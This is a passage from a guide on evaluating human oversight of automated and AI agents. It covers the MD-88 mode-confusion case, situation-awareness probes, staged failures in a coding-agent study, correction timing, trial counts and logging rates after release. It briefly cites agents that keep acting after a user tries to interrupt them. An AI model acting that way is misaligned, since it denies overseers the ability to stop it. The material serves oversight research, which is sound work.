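Mitchell and colleagues report no experiment on these proposals, and they cite early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. Written reasons could become a formality, with people typing "looks fine" every time. An organization could check for this by planting known errors among the requests, much as Anthropic's study did, and counting how many the approvers catch. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such tests but warn that monitoring approvers is a form of workplace surveillance.

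The August study is a strong argument against asking a person about every command, but a much weaker one when the agent's instructions are unclear, because the user knows what they meant and the classifier has to infer it. Hossain and colleagues likewise suggest that when the monitor lacks the evidence to judge an action, it should ask a person and state what is missing. People also supervise agents in ways that prompts don't measure. Usage records cited by Wu and colleagues show that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often.

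An approver who faces a penalty for refusing is back in the authority-responsibility double bind. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and choosing approvers who don't benefit from the output. Otherwise, a developer with a deadline has good reason to approve the live site without checking that the booking form works.

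## Test whether people can see and redirect the automation

A careful approver with plenty of time will still miss a problem if the display hides it. An assessor should look for such faults in three stages, ordered by effort and risk. Checks on the design alone come first because they need no participants and can cover every case the designers have described. Tests with people come next because a design that is consistent on paper may still confuse them. Records from real use come last because, although they cover situations nobody thought to test, mistakes by then do real damage.

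The easiest check is to go through the interdependence table and find the display or control that meets each requirement. This catches missing displays and controls, but it doesn't show whether the existing ones behave as users expect.

### Compare the machine with the user's picture of it

In formal interface verification, an analyst describes the machine as a set of states and the events that move it between them. The analyst uses the same format to describe what users see and what they were taught. A program then runs both descriptions through every possible sequence of events and reports each mismatch as a possible automation surprise.

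The best-known example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. In *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999) analyzed one of the study's five altitude errors. When an MD-88 crew arms altitude capture, the autopilot stops the climb at the altitude they have selected. Near that altitude, the autopilot enters a mode called ALT CAP, which levels the plane off smoothly. The autopilot then disarms capture because the leveling-off has begun.

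One crew was climbing to 5,000 feet with altitude capture armed. A little above 4,000 feet, the autopilot entered altitude capture mode (ALT CAP). A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to set a climb of about 4,000 feet per minute. This put the autopilot into vertical speed mode, so it would no longer stop the climb. As the plane passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." The plane leveled off at about 5,500 feet.

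| Event | Pilot's picture | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Captain arms capture | Capture is on | Capture is armed |
| Plane nears 5,000 feet | Capture is on | Leveling off, capture disarmed |
| Captain turns the wheel | Capture is on | Climbing with no limit |

Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, automated the comparison with a program called Murφ, which explores every state a system can reach. His imagined pilot thinks that capture stays on until the plane reaches the selected altitude or the pilot turns it off. Murφ tested one condition in every state:

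pilot thinks capture is on = capture is armed, or the autopilot is in ALT CAP

Murφ found the captain's sequence in 0.24 seconds. Nancy Leveson and Palmer had already found the same fault by hand and had proposed keeping capture armed until the plane reached its altitude. When Rushby made that change, Murφ found a new disagreement. If the pilot pressed altitude hold during the climb, the autopilot disarmed capture, but the pilot would think it was still armed. Rushby corrected this and found another disagreement, in which a second press of the capture button during the leveling-off disarmed capture but the plane went on leveling off. He then made the autopilot ignore the button at that stage, and the two descriptions agreed in all seven reachable states.

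Automation can behave as its user expects and still be hard to redirect. In Rushby's final version, a pilot who wants to cancel the leveling-off must first choose another mode and then press the button. An assessor should also ask how many steps the user needs to get from each state to the one they want.

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a related method that adds a description of the task, meaning the differences between machine states that the user needs to tell apart. It searches for three faults:

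- the user's picture puts the machine in the wrong state;
- the machine can change in a way that the user's picture leaves out;
- the user's picture includes a change that the machine will not make.

Testing can show that a display is inadequate even for a perfectly trained user. Suppose the MD-88 had only a "capture on" light, which stayed lit both while capture was armed and while the plane was leveling off. Turning the wheel would leave capture on if it was armed but cancel it during the leveling-off, so no pilot could predict the result from the light. The real annunciator did distinguish the two states, because the field for armed modes went blank when the leveling-off began, but the captain had a tenth of a second to see this before he turned the wheel.

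Rushby also tested a forgetful pilot by adding an event that randomly flips the pilot's belief about capture. Murφ found many errors. Rushby then added a light showing whether capture was armed and had the pilot check it before every action. After that, no pilot action led to a surprise. This result supports adding the light, but it assumes that pilots check it, and the eye-tracking studies showed that real pilots often don't look.

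The method finds surprises that could happen but does not show how often they will. Its results also depend on the descriptions it is given, and Rushby says he had no idea whether his matched the real autopilot. His model has no clock, so it cannot represent a captain who acts a tenth of a second too late. He also notes that it leaves out the demands on an operator's attention.

Nobody can list the states of a large language model this way, but the software around it usually has only a few, such as running, waiting for approval and paused. Suppose users think "paused" means nothing is changing, but the pause button only stops the agent from issuing new commands. A model checker would find the state in which the agent is paused while an earlier command is still deleting files. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists, as one type of failure, agents that carry on after a user tries to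 interrupt them.

### Pause the simulation and ask

An assessor can find out what people understand at a given moment by stopping a simulation, blanking the screens and questioning them. According to *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025), this technique, known as SAGAT, is the most common objective test of situation awareness. The questions cover what the person has noticed, what it means and what will happen next. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025), researchers questioned people five times per trial, asking one question of each kind about each robot vehicle.

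In the MD-88 case, an assessor could stop the simulation two seconds after the captain turned the wheel and ask which pitch mode was active, whether anything would stop the climb, and how high the plane would be in a minute. A captain who answered "vertical speed, yes, 5,000 feet" would have read the label correctly but misunderstood what it meant, because at 4,000 feet per minute the plane would be above 8,000 feet by then.

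The answers need a fair score. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of an interface for supervising drones, compares them with what the simulation logged at the moment of the pause:

score = items both true and named ÷ items either true or named

If drones 2 and 3 have low batteries and the operator names 3 and 4, the score is one third. Naming all four drones would score one half, so the assessor should report wrong answers separately. For questions about the future, *FleetScape* gives a point if the answer is consistent with the reason given for it. A stricter test is to let the simulation continue without human input and check whether the forecast comes true.

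Pausing a run to ask about altitude capture prompts people to watch it afterward, so the assessor should vary the questions and keep some runs without pauses. People can also answer every question correctly and still be unable to change what the machine does, so that ability needs a separate test.

### Stage failures and wrong actions

In a staged failure, the assessor makes the automation do something wrong and records whether the person notices and corrects it, much as Anthropic did when it swapped commands in permission prompts. The test also needs correct runs, because without them someone who stops the machine every time would get a perfect score.

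Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, ran such a test with a coding agent. Thirty-six participants each did six short Python tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the required tests fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the tests did not catch. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

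People easily found the visible defects, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent ones for which the researchers had results. The table shows how far they got.

| What the person did | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required tests | 65 of 71 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that showed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect from that evidence | 30 |
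| Fixed it | 26, and two more by other routes |

In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Most people who failed to correct a defect were willing to check the code but did not choose a check that could expose the fault. A display that listed the untested requirements might help, though the researchers did not try one. Four people recognized a defect but failed to fix it, and better information about the defect might not help them.

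The order of the trials may also matter. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the pattern suggestive. If it holds, a test that packs failures close together will make people look more vigilant than they are at work. The assessor should let people do a long stretch of ordinary work before the first failure, and report that failure separately.

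The choice of faults can greatly change the result. People fixed 8% of the silent defects in one task and 75% in another. Someone outside the design team should choose the faults before the test, preferably from real incidents.

### Time the whole correction

Assessors should time the response from the first cue on any display until the machine is back on an acceptable course. In the MD-88 case, the first cue was the change to ALT CAP, and the plane reached 5,000 feet roughly 15 seconds later. It then rose another 500 feet while its climb rate fell from 4,000 feet per minute to zero, which takes another 15 seconds at an average of 2,000 feet per minute. An assessor who stopped timing when the captain spoke would record about half the true time.

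Timing each stage of an intervention separately shows what to repair. A long delay before the person notices the problem suggests a fault in the display. A long delay between noticing and acting suggests that the person can't decide what to do or can't find the control. If the action takes too long to work, the designer needs a faster control or an earlier warning.

Leaving out people who never make the correction makes the design look better than it is. If 14 of 20 people correct a fault in an average of 8 seconds and six never do, the main result is that 30% failed. Evaluations of computer-use agents seldom measure correction. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that most agent benchmarks don't measure how well a system supports human oversight, and their own final study timed people only until they had judged the agent's answer, before any repair.

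### Why ratings are a poor substitute

Asking people whether they trust a system and feel in control of it is much easier than testing whether they can see and redirect what it does, but people can't take into account a failure they haven't noticed. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 trials in which they missed a silent defect.

Confidence can also rise without a matching gain in accuracy, as it did with the new interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested. Among people who accepted a wrong answer, average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. Trust ratings are even harder to interpret, because higher trust is an improvement only if it is warranted.

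Ratings do have some uses. Low satisfaction may predict that people will switch a display off, although the pilots who liked NASA's predicted path often stopped using it when they were busy. In the coding study, people's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked averaged 4.14 for the silent defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. These ratings were useful mainly for comparing one person's own tasks, since people use the scale differently.

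### How many trials are enough

Suppose the assessor wants to estimate the share of failures that people catch, to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. The usual formula is

trials = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ 0.05²

where p is the true share. The result is largest when p is 0.5, at 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0025, or about 385 trials. If the assessor has good reason to expect a share near 90%, 139 will do. With 71 trials and 28 successes, the coding study's estimate of 39% has a margin of about 11 points either way.

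The formula assumes the trials are independent, but results from the same person tend to be alike. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of trials per person and r is how strongly one person's results resemble each other. With ten trials per person and an r of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8, so the assessor needs about 1,080 trials, or 108 people. It is therefore usually better to add people than to give each person more trials.

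A perfect score on a small test also doesn't show that failures are rare. If people fail to correct a fault 5% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 60 trials is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. So 60 trials without a failure rule out failure rates much above 5%, but not lower ones. If people fail 1% of the time, a flawless run of 60 is more likely than not. As with the sample of cleared transcripts, ruling out much rarer failures takes thousands of clean trials, and few organizations can run that many with people. For rare and serious failures, it makes more sense to limit the damage than to try to prove that someone will always step in.

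### What to log after release

Mitchell and colleagues argue that testing before release can't cover everything because nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take. They add that most organizations deploying agents can't afford thorough tests of long tasks. An organization should therefore keep measuring during use, starting with four rates.

| Rate | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
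|---|---|---|
| Interruptions per 100 tasks | The agent often goes off course | It falls when the agent improves, and also when people stop watching |
| Finished actions that people reverse | Mistakes that got past supervision | It leaves out mistakes nobody noticed or nobody could undo |
| Rejected approvals | The agent asks for things people don't want | A low rate fits both harmless requests and unread prompts |
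| Corrections made after the action took effect | Cues that come too late | It leaves out errors nobody corrected |

Interruption rates also don't measure much of the work of supervising. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers set limits in advance, plan with the agent, watch it work and review the result. A developer who sets good limits may rarely interrupt. Some developers also treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct, so a mistake that passes the tests may never appear in any of these rates. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* cites an access check, written by the company Lovable's coding agent, that let in people it should have blocked and shipped unnoticed in more than 170 apps.

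Counts of clicks and keystrokes are also a poor measure of attention. In the coding study, people who fixed a silent defect spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. The people who fixed it were probably reading or thinking, but an activity log would show them as less busy.

Measuring how well people catch an agent's mistakes requires an estimate of how many mistakes it made, as well as a count of how many they interrupted. Suppose people interrupt an agent's mistakes in 45 of 1,000 tasks in March and the same number in June. If an audit estimates that the agent made 60 such mistakes in March and 120 in June, the share caught fell from 75% to 38% even though the interruption rate stayed the same. To make that estimate, auditors need to examine a random sample of finished tasks, including those that drew no complaints.

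### Acceptance checklist

The organization should set the limits in this list before testing starts, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

1. Every requirement in the interdependence table has a working display or control.
2. A comparison of the machine with the user's picture of it covers every mode, and the team has resolved each disagreement and run the comparison again after each repair.
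3. People can pause or stop the system from every state, and the display shows anything that continues afterwards.
4. When an assessor pauses the system without warning, people can say what it is doing and what it will do next, and their forecasts come true often enough.
5. The staged failures include silent ones chosen by someone outside the design team. The report gives both missed failures and needless interventions.
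6. Enough people complete an effective correction in the time available, counting those who never respond as failures.
7. Every rate comes with its margin of error and the numbers of people and trials behind it.
8. High ratings for trust or satisfaction do not make up for a failed item.
9. A named person reviews the logs and a random sample of finished work, and repeats the relevant tests when the model, the modes or the kind of task changes.
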